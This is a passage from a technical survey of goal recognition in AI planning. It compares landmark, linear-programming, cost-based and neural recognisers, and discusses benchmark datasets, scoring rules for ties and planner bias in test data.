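Pick-Up B doesn't change the scores because the landmark requires both B in the hand and A clear, and the action's preconditions and effects include only the first. In this example, only the two Stack actions change the scores, so the goals stay tied in any record without them.

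A goal's score never falls as observations accumulate, because an achieved landmark stays achieved and the number of landmarks is fixed. Once the whole plan has been observed accurately, the true goal scores 1, so no other goal can score higher, though another may tie. Gusmão and colleagues tested landmark scoring on four domains and found that its accuracy rose from 45% when a tenth of the plan was visible to 99% when all of it was.

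### How many goals to return

The recogniser returns every goal whose score is within a threshold θ of the highest. Pereira and colleagues give an example in which an agent is using blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. After the agent moves E from A to D, the completion scores are 0.66 for RED, 0.54 for BED and 0.58 for SAD. The recogniser returns only RED at θ = 0, RED and SAD at θ = 0.1, and all three words at θ = 0.2.

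A higher θ makes the returned set more likely to include the true goal but also less informative. The table shows how Pereira and colleagues' completion score performed on 1,076 blocks problems with about 20 candidate goals each. Each cell gives how often the returned set included the true goal, then the average number of goals in the set. The last column gives results for the relaxed-plan version of Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method.

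| Plan observed | θ = 0 | θ = 10% | θ = 20% | Relaxed plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40%, 1.1 | 59%, 4.6 | 86%, 8.9 | 87%, 7.8 |
| 30% | 51%, 1.1 | 79%, 4.0 | 92%, 7.8 | 87%, 3.6 |
| 50% | 65%, 1.1 | 86%, 3.1 | 99%, 6.1 | 98%, 2.6 |
| 70% | 85%, 1.1 | 96%, 2.5 | 100%, 3.8 | 98%, 1.8 |
| 100% | 100%, 1.1 | 100%, 1.8 | 100%, 2.5 | 100%, 1.5 |

In this domain, the method of Pereira and colleagues has a clear advantage only in speed, although they describe it as both faster and more accurate than earlier methods. With half the plan visible, relaxed plans found the true goal more often than landmarks with θ = 10%, and returned fewer goals. They took about 2.5 seconds per problem, compared with 0.2 seconds for landmarks. The landmark method did better on long plans. In a domain where robots and cranes move containers around a dock, complete plans averaged 52 actions. Given the whole plan,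 landmarks always found the goal and took 0.6 seconds, while relaxed plans found it 68% of the time and took 25 seconds.

The uniqueness score usually returned fewer goals than the completion score but was somewhat less accurate. In the blocks domain with half the plan visible and θ = 10%, it found the true goal 78% of the time and returned 2.2 goals on average.

At θ = 0, with only 10% of the plan visible, the recogniser nearly always returned a single goal, and it was wrong 60% of the time. This is surprising because sparse observations should leave many goals tied. Ties were probably rare because the 20 goals, unlike the two in the four-block example, aren't mirror images of each other. Some have a larger share of landmarks that hold at the start, which gives them a lead unrelated to the agent's behaviour.

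### Counting actions with a linear program

The second method estimates the same kind of cost difference as Ramírez and Geffner's, but without searching for plans. Santos, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2021), in *An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning*, developed it from a planning technique called operator counting. Each action a gets a variable Y_a, the number of times it occurs in the plan. A solver then minimises the total cost

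Σ cost(a) × Y_a

subject to constraints that every real plan for the goal must satisfy. If the variables have to be whole numbers, this is an integer program. A linear program also allows fractions, which makes it much easier to solve.

Some of the constraints come from landmarks. If every plan must contain at least one action from a certain group, the counts for that group must add up to at least 1. Other constraints track how often each fact becomes true and false. For goal 1, Stack B A and Stack D C must each occur at least once, and B and D must each leave the table. C must become clear, which requires Unstack A C. That action leaves A in the hand and not clear, so the agent must also put A down before B can go on it. The minimum is six actions, which is also the length of the shortest plan. Goal 2 also needs six.

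The recogniser now adds the observations as constraints and solves the program again. If the observations include Stack B A, that action's count must be at least 1. The minimum for goal 1 is still six, but goal 2 now needs Unstack B A too, so its minimum rises to eight. The differences are 0 and 2, so the recogniser picks goal 1.

The minimum is always a lower bound on the cost of a real plan, but the counts don't specify an order, and there may be no order in which the actions would work. Adding constraints brings the bound closer to the true cost. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* adds landmarks from the observations themselves, since a plan that contains an observed action must also achieve its preconditions. In tests with accurate records of optimal plans, this improved the average score from 0.77 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, with almost no effect on run time.

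### Missing and false observations

Missing actions don't break any constraints, because each observation only sets a minimum count. But with very few observations, several goals may have similar costs, and picking the cheapest is then risky. Meneguzzi, Miotto and colleagues (2019), in an earlier version of *An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning*, use the program's own result to estimate how much of the plan is missing. If m is the lowest minimum for any goal with the observations included, and the recogniser has seen k actions, then about m − k actions are missing. In the simpler of their two algorithms, the recogniser returns every goal whose minimum is at most m × U, where

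U = 1 + (m − k)/m

With only Stack B A observed, m is 6 and k is 1, so the limit is 11 actions and the recogniser returns both goals. After the first five actions, the limit is 7 and only goal 1 remains. Unlike θ, the margin shrinks automatically as the recogniser observes more actions. It can also be too wide, since Stack B A alone was enough to separate the two goals.

False observations are more damaging because, as in Ramírez and Geffner's compilation, the plan has to include them. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* therefore lets the solver ignore some of them. If ε is the expected share of false observations, a plan must include at least |O| − ⌊ε|O|⌋ of the |O| observations, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In the paper's example, two destinations are each three steps away. The agent takes a roundabout seven-step route to the first, and a faulty sensor adds an eighth step. If the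 plan must include all eight, the minimum is 13 steps for the true destination and 11 for the other, so the recogniser picks the wrong one. With ε = 0.2, the solver may ignore one step. The minimums become 7 and 9, so the recogniser picks the right one.

This allowance can make goals harder to distinguish when the record is accurate. If the recogniser sees the first five actions of the four-block plan and ε is 0.2, the solver can ignore Stack B A, the only observation that counts against goal 2, so the goals tie again. Rounding also means that with fewer than five observations and the same ε, the solver can't ignore any of them, even though a single false observation matters most in a short record.

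Landmark scores need no special rule for noise, since many false actions don't achieve a landmark. Pereira and colleagues added two false actions to each record in a domain about moving keys on a grid. With half the plan visible, the completion score (θ = 0) still found the true goal 86% of the time, while the relaxed-plan method found it 4% of the time.

### How the three methods compare

*Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* compares the three approaches on 12 domains. It scores them by agreement ratio, which compares the goals a recogniser returns with a reference set calculated from the costs of actual plans. The ratio is the number of goals in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so it penalises both missing and superfluous goals.

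| Test data | Cost-based | Landmarks | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal plans, 10% observed | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Optimal plans, 50% observed | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Optimal plans, 100% observed | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Optimal plans, average | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Optimal plans with false observations, average | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Suboptimal plans, average | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
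| Suboptimal plans with false observations, average | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Time per problem, optimal plans without false observations | 0.29 s | 0.0 s | 0.63 s |

The linear program has the best average score on all four data sets, though its lead over the cost-based method is small when the observations are accurate. The linear program helps most when observations are sparse or noisy. The blocks domain is an exception. With suboptimal plans, false observations and half the plan visible, the cost-based method scored 0.55 there, compared with 0.42 for the linear program and 0.28 for landmarks.

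The paper's text reports that the linear program is twice as fast as the cost-based method, but its tables show the linear program taking about twice as long. Solving the program takes only 0.01 to 0.02 seconds of the 0.63-second total, and preparation takes most of the rest, so a better implementation could be much faster.

The scores in the cost-based column probably come from a fast approximation rather than exact planning. With an entire optimal plan visible, an exact recogniser should match the reference set almost perfectly, but the cost-based recogniser scored 0.89 in about half a second. The table therefore doesn't show that linear programs are more accurate than an optimal planner with enough time.

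### What the faster methods give up

If the agent follows an optimal plan and the observations are accurate, Ramírez and Geffner's exact 2009 test never rejects the true goal, however few actions are observed. The faster methods lack this guarantee unless the whole plan is observed.

Suppose the four-block problem has a third candidate goal, B on the table and D on C. B is already on the table, so this goal starts with a completion score of (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75, compared with 0.42 for the other two. Unstack A C doesn't change the scores, so with θ = 0 the recogniser returns only goal 3. The exact test would keep all three goals, because every shortest plan for each of them starts with that action. After all six actions, goals 1 and 3 tie at 1.00, although goal 3 isn't satisfied because B is now on A. The method still counts the landmark "B is on the table" as achieved because it doesn't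 check whether it's still true.

The linear program handles this case correctly, since including Stack B A adds four actions to goal 3 and none to goal 1. But it can go wrong when order matters. Suppose the record shows Stack B A and then Unstack A C. The agent must have put B on A while A was still on C, then taken B off to free A. The shortest plan that fits this record has ten actions for either goal 1 or goal 2, so exact planning leaves them tied. The linear program ignores the order and gives minimums of six and eight, so it favours goal 1. Landmark scores have the same problem. Pereira and colleagues tried scores that took landmark order into account and found almost no advantage on their test problems, so cases like this may be rare in practice.

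### Why networks usually compete with these methods

Neural network studies typically use thousands of test problems, which makes exact planning impractical as a comparison. When Pereira and colleagues ran Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method with an optimal planner, each blocks problem averaged about 21 minutes. At that rate, all 1,076 blocks problems would take 16 days on one processor core, while landmark scoring would take about three minutes. Sohrabi and colleagues' method, which generates 1,000 plans per goal, exceeded the 20-minute limit in 14 of the 15 domains.

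Landmarks can also be used to filter out goals before calling the planner, which reduces the number of calls but sometimes lowers accuracy. In a domain where a ferry transports cars, filtering cut the average time of the 2010 method from 663 to 54 seconds with half the plan visible, and raised its accuracy from 67% to 99%. In the blocks domain, the time fell from 1,284 to 445 seconds, but accuracy dropped from 84% to 52% because the filter often removed the true goal.

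Landmark scoring is fast, needs no training, and comes with a public set of test problems from 15 domains. Chiari and colleagues tested GRNet against it, and Gusmão and colleagues used it as the symbolic baseline for language models. However, with θ = 0 and 30% of the plan visible, the completion score found the right goal in only half of the blocks problems, while the relaxed-plan method reached 87% by returning three or four goals. A network that beats landmark scoring under those conditions may still be less accurate than a slower symbolic method.

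## Choosing test problems and measures of accuracy

Most published comparisons of goal recognisers use either the original set of test problems by Ramírez and Geffner or a larger set that Pereira and Meneguzzi built from it. The comparisons vary more in how they score the answers. A recogniser's ranking on the same problems can change with the scoring rule.

### The standard test sets

Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 test set covers six domains. Three are variants of well-known planning benchmarks: spelling words with blocks, moving keys on a grid and delivering packages. The other three cover network intrusion, a student's activities on a campus and cooking. Ramírez and Geffner derived these three by hand from other researchers' plan libraries. Each domain has 15 problems at each of five levels of observability, from 10% to 100%. With only 15 problems, one more correct answer raises a domain's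 accuracy at that level by almost seven percentage points.

Pereira and Meneguzzi's *Goal and Plan Recognition Dataset* has 15 domains and the same five levels. The new domains include dock robots, satellites, lifts and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Each problem is an archive of five files: the domain description, the initial state, the candidate goals, the observed actions and the true goal. The table shows the sizes Pereira and colleagues give for six of the domains, and its last column shows the chance that a random guess is right.

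| Domain | Problems | Candidate goals | Actions in a full plan | Actions seen at "10%" | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 1,076 | 20 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 5% |
| Intrusion detection | 465 | 15 | 13.1 | 1.9 | 7% |
| Logistics | 673 | 10.5 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 10% |
| Dock robots | 364 | 7.25 | 51.9 | 5.7 | 14% |
| Kitchen | 75 | 3 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 33% |
| Campus | 75 | 2 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 50% |

An average over these domains mixes very different tasks. In the campus domain, observing 10% of the actions means seeing one out of five or six, and a random guess gives the right goal half the time.

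Four domains (campus, kitchen, intrusion detection and the grid) also come in noisy versions, with 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the plan visible. Every noisy record contains two false actions, whatever its length, so they make up a third of a record with four true actions but only an eleventh of one with 20. The proportion of noise therefore rises as less of the plan is visible, and a drop in accuracy could come from the missing actions or from the extra noise.

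### How a planner produces a problem

The "agent" in these test sets is normally a planning program. To make a problem, a researcher:

1. takes an initial state and a list of candidate goals, and picks one goal as the true one;
2. runs a planner to find a plan for that goal;
3. deletes actions at random until the chosen percentage remains, keeping the rest in order;
4. gives the recogniser the remaining actions and the list, and keeps the true goal for scoring.

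Pereira and colleagues used several planners for step 2, which produced both optimal and suboptimal plans. Gusmão and colleagues report that step 3 was run up to three times per plan at each level, and duplicates were discarded. In the dock domain, this gave 28 problems at full observability and 84 at each partial level, so each set of 84 comes from 28 plans.

Small differences in accuracy are hard to interpret when 84 test problems come from 28 plans, with three selections of observations from each. If a recogniser solves 60% of 84 independent problems, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. With 28 independent problems, it is about 18 points. The real margin is somewhere in between, because selections from the same plan are neither identical nor independent.

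Many problems also share an initial state. Once someone has written an initial state and a list of goals, the easiest way to get more problems is to choose another goal from the list or delete different actions from a plan. Chiari and colleagues point out that in Pereira and colleagues' test set, all the plans for a given list of goals begin in the same state. A recogniser can then repeat its mistakes from problem to problem. For example, if many of one goal's landmarks already hold in the initial state, that goal can have the same advantage every time. Chiari and colleagues therefore added problems with other initial states, which raised the number of problems in some domains from 84 to about 6,000.

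Another difficulty is that the true goal isn't always the one that best fits the observed actions. Even with an optimal planner, Ramírez and Geffner's method ranked the true goal first or joint first in only 75% of the grid problems when 10% of the plan was visible. They regard this as reasonable, since another goal may predict the few observed actions better. The highest achievable accuracy is often below 100%, and the test sets don't include that figure.

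### Credit for ties

When a recogniser returns k goals as its joint best answer, the most common scoring rule gives full credit if the true goal is among them. Ramírez and Geffner call the result Q, for quality, and most later papers call it accuracy. Another rule picks one of the tied goals at random and gives credit only if it is the true one. A third gives 1/k of a point if the set contains the true goal and zero if it does not. Gusmão and colleagues call the average score under this third rule precision.

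Precision can also mean the number of correct goals returned across all problems, divided by the total number of goals returned. This equals accuracy divided by spread, the ratio that *The More the Merrier?!* uses to compare ways of finding landmarks.

Suppose two recognisers each face ten problems. Recogniser A always returns one goal and is right five times. Recogniser B returns only the true goal in four problems, and in the other six it returns five goals, including the true one.

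| Measure | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| True goal anywhere in the set | 50% | 100% |
| Random choice among tied goals | 50% | 52% on average |
| 1/k credit | 50% | 52% |
| Accuracy divided by spread | 50% | 29% |
| Spread | 1.0 | 3.4 |

Depending on the scoring rule, B is twice as good as A, about equal or clearly worse. Picking one of the k returned goals at random gives the same score on average as awarding 1/k credit when the true goal is among them. But a single run with random choice could give B anything from 40% to 100%, so 1/k credit is the better rule for a small test set. It also doesn't reward a recogniser for padding its answer with extra goals. If a recogniser returns k goals at random from a list of n, the set contains the true goal with probability k/n and then scores 1/k, so the expected score is 1/n for any k. If every set containing the true goal counted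 as fully correct, returning the whole list would guarantee 100%.

Accuracy divided by spread penalises large sets of returned goals more heavily, because a problem with 20 returned goals adds as much to the total spread as 20 problems with one each. None of these measures reflects whether a recogniser's probabilities are realistic, so a true goal ranked first with a probability of 0.3 scores the same as one with 0.99.

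The choice of measure matters in practice too. Gusmão and colleagues compared the landmark recogniser with several language models, including GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI with downloadable weights. These are their results for the blocks domain:

| Plan observed | Accuracy: landmarks | Accuracy: GPT-OSS | 1/k credit: landmarks | 1/k credit: GPT-OSS | Spread: landmarks | Spread: GPT-OSS |
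|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 63% | 38% | 20% | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 56% | 63% | 51% | 33% | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 63% | 70% | 59% | 44% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 70% | 84% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 99% | 86% | 95% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With 10% of the plan visible, GPT-OSS leads landmarks by 19 points in accuracy but trails by 18 points under 1/k credit. Dividing accuracy by spread gives about 10% for GPT-OSS and 34% for landmarks. With the whole plan visible, landmarks are slightly ahead in accuracy, and GPT-OSS is ahead under 1/k credit.

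In the campus domain, which has two candidate goals, GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) scored 100% accuracy at every level of observability. Gusmão and colleagues take this as a sign that general world knowledge is enough in such a simple domain. But at 10% observability, GPT-4o returned an average of 1.9 goals, and its 1/k score was 53%, compared with 50% for always returning both goals. These figures mean that it returned a single goal on only one of the 15 problems.

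The same issue affects comparisons between symbolic methods. With 30% of a blocks plan visible, Ramírez and Geffner's relaxed-plan method found the true goal far more often than landmark scoring at θ = 0, but dividing accuracy by spread reverses the ranking, with 24% for relaxed plans and 46% for landmarks.

The appropriate rule depends on how the output will be used. If a person or a slower program will choose among the remaining goals, losing the true goal is the worst outcome, so full credit for ties makes sense. If a robot must act on one goal immediately, 1/k credit is closer to how often it will choose correctly. Reporting accuracy, 1/k credit and spread together covers both cases.

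A low spread isn't always good, since a recogniser can lower it by not answering. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B had a spread of only 0.1 across the four domains at 10% observability because it usually returned no goal.

### Counting every candidate as a separate question

Some papers use "accuracy" in the sense common in machine learning, where each candidate goal is a separate true-or-false question:

accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / number of candidates

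With 20 candidates, this measure is very generous:

| Answer | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The true goal only | 20 | 100% |
| The true goal and one wrong goal | 19 | 95% |
| No goal | 19 | 95% |
| One wrong goal | 18 | 90% |
| All 20 goals | 1 | 5% |

If accuracy is the share of candidate goals labelled correctly, a recogniser that names one wrong goal out of 20 makes two errors, because it labels a false goal as true and the true goal as false. It labels the other 18 correctly, so a recogniser that always names one wrong goal scores 90%, and one that never names a goal scores 95%. With two candidates, naming the wrong one scores 0%, so average accuracy also depends heavily on the number of goals per problem.

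Abdelwahed and colleagues define accuracy this way. Pereira and colleagues print the same formula, but they can't have used it to get their results. At θ = 0, they report 40% accuracy on blocks problems with about 20 candidate goals, where the recogniser almost always returned one goal. The formula would give at least about 90%. In their worked example, a recogniser that includes the true goal in 6 of 15 problems scores 40%, which confirms that they used the ordinary rule with full credit for ties.

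### When the test data reflects a planner's habits

Many goals have several equally good plans, but a planner may consistently prefer one of them. Planner bias refers to patterns in the data that come from such preferences, not from the goal.

In the four-block example, a network can learn to identify the goal from the third action if the training plans always build the tower on A first. The table shows how each recogniser would perform if it saw only the first three actions and both goals were equally common.

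| Test plans | Network | Model-based, 1/k credit | Model-based, full credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower on A always first | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Order chosen at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Tower on C always first | 0% | 50% | 100% |

If the test data comes from the same planner as the training data, the network appears to identify goals that the domain model can't determine, but the test can't show whether the agents the network will later observe share the planner's habit. The last column also shows that a lenient tie rule can hide the symbolic recogniser's inability to choose between goals.

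Planner bias can affect the scores of symbolic recognisers too, although they have no training data. Every plan for a goal achieves all of that goal's landmarks, but some plans also achieve landmarks of other goals. A planner that tends to avoid those plans makes the problems easier.

### Five plans for every goal

Abdelwahed and colleagues (February 2026) tried to remove planner bias by testing recognisers on several plans for the same goal. For every task in Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 set, they used SymK, a top-k planner, to generate the five best plans. They then deleted actions at random from each plan in the usual way. Their procedure can also add noise as a percentage of the record, which avoids the problem with always adding two false actions.

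A new measure, the Version Coverage Score (VCS), is the share of a goal's versions, each with a different plan, that the recogniser solves. If it recognises the goal in three of five versions, the VCS is 0.6. A recogniser counts as "resilient" for that goal if its VCS reaches a chosen threshold T. With five versions, a threshold of 0.2 requires one success and a threshold of 1 requires five.

They tested only the landmark recogniser. The table gives its precision, in percent, for each requirement.

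| Plan observed | T = 0 | At least 1 of 5 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 57 | 45 | 31 | 22 | 13 |
| 30% | 85 | 78 | 70 | 61 | 49 | 35 |
| 50% | 91 | 90 | 86 | 80 | 70 | 54 |
| 70% | 95 | 95 | 93 | 90 | 87 | 77 |
| 100% | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 93 |

At 10% observability, precision falls from 81 to 13 when the recogniser must succeed on every version. With the whole plan visible, it falls only from 95 to 93, so the choice of plan hardly matters. The recogniser returns between 1.1 and 1.5 goals on average, so it usually gives a single answer even when it has little evidence.

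The first column is a poor baseline, though, because every goal meets a threshold of 0, even a goal with a VCS of 0, which the recogniser missed in all five versions. The fall from 57 to 13 is more informative.

Part of that fall would occur even if every plan were equally easy. A recogniser with an independent 50% chance on each version would succeed at least once for 97% of goals and all five times for 3%. The random deletions also add variation. At 10% observability, a short plan may keep only one or two actions, so whether a recogniser solves a version can depend on which actions remain. Making five random selections from a single plan would show how much of the variation comes from deletion alone, but the experiment does not include this control.

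The new problems seem about as hard for the recogniser as the old ones, although Abdelwahed and colleagues also argue that it does worse on them. On the old data, its accuracy, counted over every label, was 85% at 10% observability and 95% at 50%. On the new data, accuracy at 10% observability is 89%, 86%, 82%, 79% and 76% for the five requirements from "at least 1" to "all 5". If a goal below the threshold counts as missed, the average of these figures, 82%, is the ordinary accuracy over all versions. The same calculation gives 96% at 50% observability. The experiment does show that at low observability, the recogniser may identify a goal from one plan but miss it from another.

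Five short plans may also be much alike. In the four-block example, each goal has only two six-action plans, so a top-five planner would have to add three eight-action plans, each with two wasted moves. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest using planners designed to find diverse plans.

No one tested a neural network on this set, so it's unclear whether networks would be more or less consistent than landmarks. A network can learn from the order of actions, which landmark scores mostly ignore, and this could make it more dependent on patterns particular to the planner. Training on several plans per goal could make it less dependent. Chiari and colleagues trained GRNet on up to four plans per planning problem, all generated by the planner LPG, and its accuracy was very similar on test plans from LPG and from LAMA. This is good evidence against a strong dependence on patterns particular to LPG.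 But even with similar average accuracy, the network could recognise some goals from one plan and miss them from another, which the VCS would measure.

### What a fair comparison needs

The training and test data should come from different plans. Splitting the data by trace (a selection of actions from a plan) isn't enough, because two traces of one plan overlap. Suppose a plan has 20 actions, a training trace contains 14 of them and a test trace contains six. On average, about four of the six test actions also appear in the training trace, labeled with the correct goal. Splitting by planning problem is safer, since two plans with the same start and goal often share most of their actions.

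Chiari and colleagues describe their test problems as "not seen at training time", which could also describe a new trace from a plan used in training. However, half of their test plans came from LAMA, a planner they didn't use for training. Accuracy was about the same on those plans, so overlap between training and test plans probably doesn't explain their results.

Generating the test data with a different planner from the one used for the training data should be standard. This shows whether a learned recogniser depends on patterns specific to the training planner, though not how it would handle a person or a robot that plans differently from both planners.

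Symbolic and neural recognisers also need to be scored with the same rule for ties. Chiari and colleagues gave the landmark recogniser full credit whenever the set of goals it returned included the true one, while GRNet had to name a single goal. They acknowledge that this favours the landmark recogniser. The effect is probably modest at θ = 0. In Gusmão and colleagues' tests with 30% of the plan visible, the landmark method scored 59% with full credit and 54% with 1/k credit. GRNet's reported lead over the landmark recogniser is therefore probably a little too small.

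Finally, a comparison should report preparation time as well as prediction time. GRNet took an average of 0.06 seconds per problem and the landmark recogniser 1.16 seconds, but GRNet's figure leaves out training and the planner runs that produced its training examples. Since GRNet saves 1.1 seconds per problem, it has to solve about 3,300 problems to make up for each hour of preparation. A busy system could do that quickly, but one that handles a few problems a day could take years.

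Symbolic recognisers can do some of their work in advance too. Landmarks depend on the initial state and the goals but not on the observations, so a program that watches one agent needs to find them only once, but Pereira and colleagues include this step in every timing. Timings from separate papers are also hard to compare. Gusmão and colleagues measured 1.7 to 4.5 seconds for landmark recognition, while Pereira and colleagues never needed more than one second.

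Time limits can also distort accuracy. Pereira and colleagues stopped each run after 20 minutes. In their ferry domain, the accuracy of Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method fell from 89% when a tenth of the plan was visible to 50% when all of it was, although more evidence should have helped. The average time rose from about 4 minutes to 17 over the same range, so accuracy probably fell because more runs hit the limit. Reporting the number of unfinished runs would let readers distinguish wrong answers from missing ones.

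## Training dense, recurrent and convolutional networks on a fixed list of goals

The simplest way to build a neural goal recogniser is to treat the task as classification, with one softmax output for each goal on a fixed list. Training usually minimises categorical cross-entropy, which for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true goal. The error is 0.13 if p is 0.88 and 2.12 if p is 0.12, so confident mistakes have a large effect on the weights.

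### Early networks for games and pictures

According to Maynard and colleagues, Wookhee Min and colleagues were among the first to recognise goals with a neural network alone. In 2014 they predicted players' goals in the educational game Crystal Island from sequences of their actions, and in 2016 they switched to an LSTM. They designed the input features by hand for this one game and made no systematic comparison with symbolic methods.

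In *LSTM-Based Goal Recognition in Latent Space*, Amado, Aires and colleagues (2018) worked with pictures of simple puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and the 8-puzzle, which has eight sliding tiles in a 3 by 3 frame. One network compressed each picture into a 6 by 6 grid of zeros and ones. An LSTM then took the sequence of observed states and produced the grid for the goal, which the first network could turn back into a picture.

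One experiment compared the LSTM with two symbolic recognisers on six problems in each of six domains. With 30% of the states visible, the LSTM identified the goal in 35 of the 36 problems. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method included the true goal in 34, but it returned 4.4 of the 5.7 candidates on average, so it ruled out few. With 10% visible, the LSTM identified the goal in only 22 problems.

The symbolic recognisers were at a disadvantage because they used PDDL models that another program had derived from the pictures. With a hand-written model of the 8-puzzle and 30% of the states visible, Ramírez and Geffner's method found the goal every time and returned only 1.3 goals on average.

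### Five domains and five networks

In 2019, Maynard and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic comparison between symbolic recognisers and networks that work directly on raw observations. They used five domains:

| Domain | What the recogniser has to identify | Possible goals | Length of observed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Destination on a StarCraft map | 5 | First 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the path |
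| Intrusion detection | Aim of a hacker who can attack ten computers | 6 | 8–14 actions |
| Kitchen | Breakfast, lunch or dinner | 3 | 3–8 actions |
| Blocks | Word spelled with eight lettered blocks | 21 | 6–10 actions |
| Logistics | Deliveries of six packages in two cities | 10 | 16–22 actions |

The problems for the last four domains come from the public dataset. For navigation, the researchers placed one starting point and five destinations on each map and generated paths with a modified version of A*, a route-finding algorithm. A* chooses which cells to explore by adding the steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps remaining. The modified version adds 10 to the estimate with a probability of 0.2. This sometimes makes the estimate too high, so the agent doesn't always take the shortest path. The values 10 and 0.2 come from *L’apprentissage profond, une puissante alternative pour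 la reconnaissance d’intention* (Duhamel, 2020), the master's thesis of the co-author who ran the experiments.

The networks differ in both their design and their input:

| Network | Input | Hidden layers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Ten positions as (x, y) coordinates | Four layers of 200 units | Five destinations |
| LSTM | Ten positions, one at a time | One LSTM layer of 200 units | Five destinations |
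| Convolutional | Four-channel map of 64 by 64 cells | Eight layers of ten 3 by 3 filters | Five destinations |
| Multi-map convolutional | Four-channel map of 64 by 64 cells | Eight layers of ten 3 by 3 filters | A probability for every cell |
| Dense, for the other four domains | One-hot code for each action and its arguments | Layers of 256 and 32 units | Five units, according to the paper |

Maynard and colleagues trained the first three networks on 100 paths from a single map, with 15 passes through the data. They repeated this on different maps and averaged the accuracy over ten of them. They trained the multi-map network on all the available maps for 100 passes. In the other domains, the dense network had 1,000 to 3,000 training examples.

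All the networks were trained with cross-entropy loss and Adam, a common method for adjusting weights. They also used dropout, which switches off 10% or 20% of the units at random during training to make the network less likely to memorise its examples. This seems sensible for the dense navigation network, which learns about 126,000 weights from 100 paths.

Each network was compared with a cost-based method: Masters and Sardina's shortcut on maps, and Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method with an optimal planner in the other domains. Both methods used β = 1, but the choice of β doesn't affect accuracy because the priors were equal.

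If several goals tied for first place, the program picked one at random. In practice, this matters only for the cost-based methods, because path lengths are whole numbers and often tie, while two network outputs are almost never exactly equal.

### Accuracy and speed

The paper and Duhamel both report the accuracies only in charts, but the text describes the ranking. On single maps, the convolutional network was the most accurate, and both it and the dense network beat the cost-based shortcut. The LSTM also performed well, though the paper doesn't list it among the networks that clearly beat the shortcut.

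Maynard and colleagues suggest that convolutional filters help the network interpret a two-dimensional layout. The difference in input could also explain some of the convolutional network's lead. It received the observed path drawn on a map with obstacles, while the dense and recurrent networks received ten coordinates, however long the path was. The drawing doesn't show the order in which the agent visited the cells, but it marks the starting point, from which the order can usually be reconstructed.

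The multi-map network was close to 20% accurate on early observations, the same as guessing among five destinations, but it learned to connect a complete path with the destination at its end. Its design makes this pattern likely. The network has nine layers of 3 by 3 filters (the eight in the table and a final output layer), so each output cell draws on an area of only 19 by 19 cells. The raw score for a destination therefore can't depend on the path until the path comes within nine cells of that destination. The single-map network doesn't have this problem because its last layer connects to the whole map.

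In the other four domains, the dense network beat Ramírez and Geffner's method in almost every test. Maynard and colleagues also tried an LSTM in these domains, but it took longer to train and wasn't much more accurate. Duhamel plots these results on an axis from 80% to 100%, so the gaps were presumably less than 20 percentage points. The chart has one pair of bars for each test set and doesn't show how accuracy changed with the share of the plan observed.

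The paper gives these approximate times for navigation:

| Method | Preparation or training | One prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 10 s | 10 µs |
| LSTM | 30 s | 4 ms |
| Convolutional network | 10 s | 4 ms |
| Multi-map convolutional network | 20 min | 4 ms |
| Ramírez and Geffner's method | None | 1 s |
| Masters and Sardina's shortcut | 7 s | 10 µs |

The most accurate network was 400 times slower than the shortcut, but it could still make 250 predictions a second. The training times do not include collecting or generating the labelled paths.

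### Goals or habits?

The result surprised Maynard and colleagues, who had expected the cost-based methods to perform better. They suggest that the path generator showed a form of planner bias, repeatedly choosing similar routes to the same destination even when others were equally short, and that the networks learned these preferences.

A small example shows how much such a habit could help. On an open grid, destination A is four cells right and two up from the start, and destination B is two cells right and four up. Each has 15 shortest routes of six steps. Suppose first that the agent always goes as far right as it needs to and then up. On the way to B, its first three steps are right, right, up. Both destinations are now three steps away, so a cost-based recogniser scores them equally. A network trained on this agent can identify B as the destination, because the agent would have gone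 right again if it were heading for A.

The network could also do better than the cost formulas when the agent has no habit to learn. If the agent picks one of the 15 shortest routes to its goal at random, its first step is to the right on two thirds of the routes to A and one third of those to B. The cost formulas don't reflect this difference because they don't count routes.

The table compares the cost-based method with the best possible learned recogniser for each kind of agent, assuming that both destinations are equally common:

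| Steps seen, out of six | Random routes: cost-based | Random routes: learned | Right first: cost-based | Right first: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 75% | 100% |

The advantage on random routes comes from the layout of the grid, so it should carry over to any agent without strong preferences. The additional advantage on "right first" routes disappears if the agent drops that habit. Maynard and colleagues tested the networks only on paths from the generator that produced the training paths, so their results can't separate the two advantages. Testing the same networks on randomly chosen shortest paths would have separated them.

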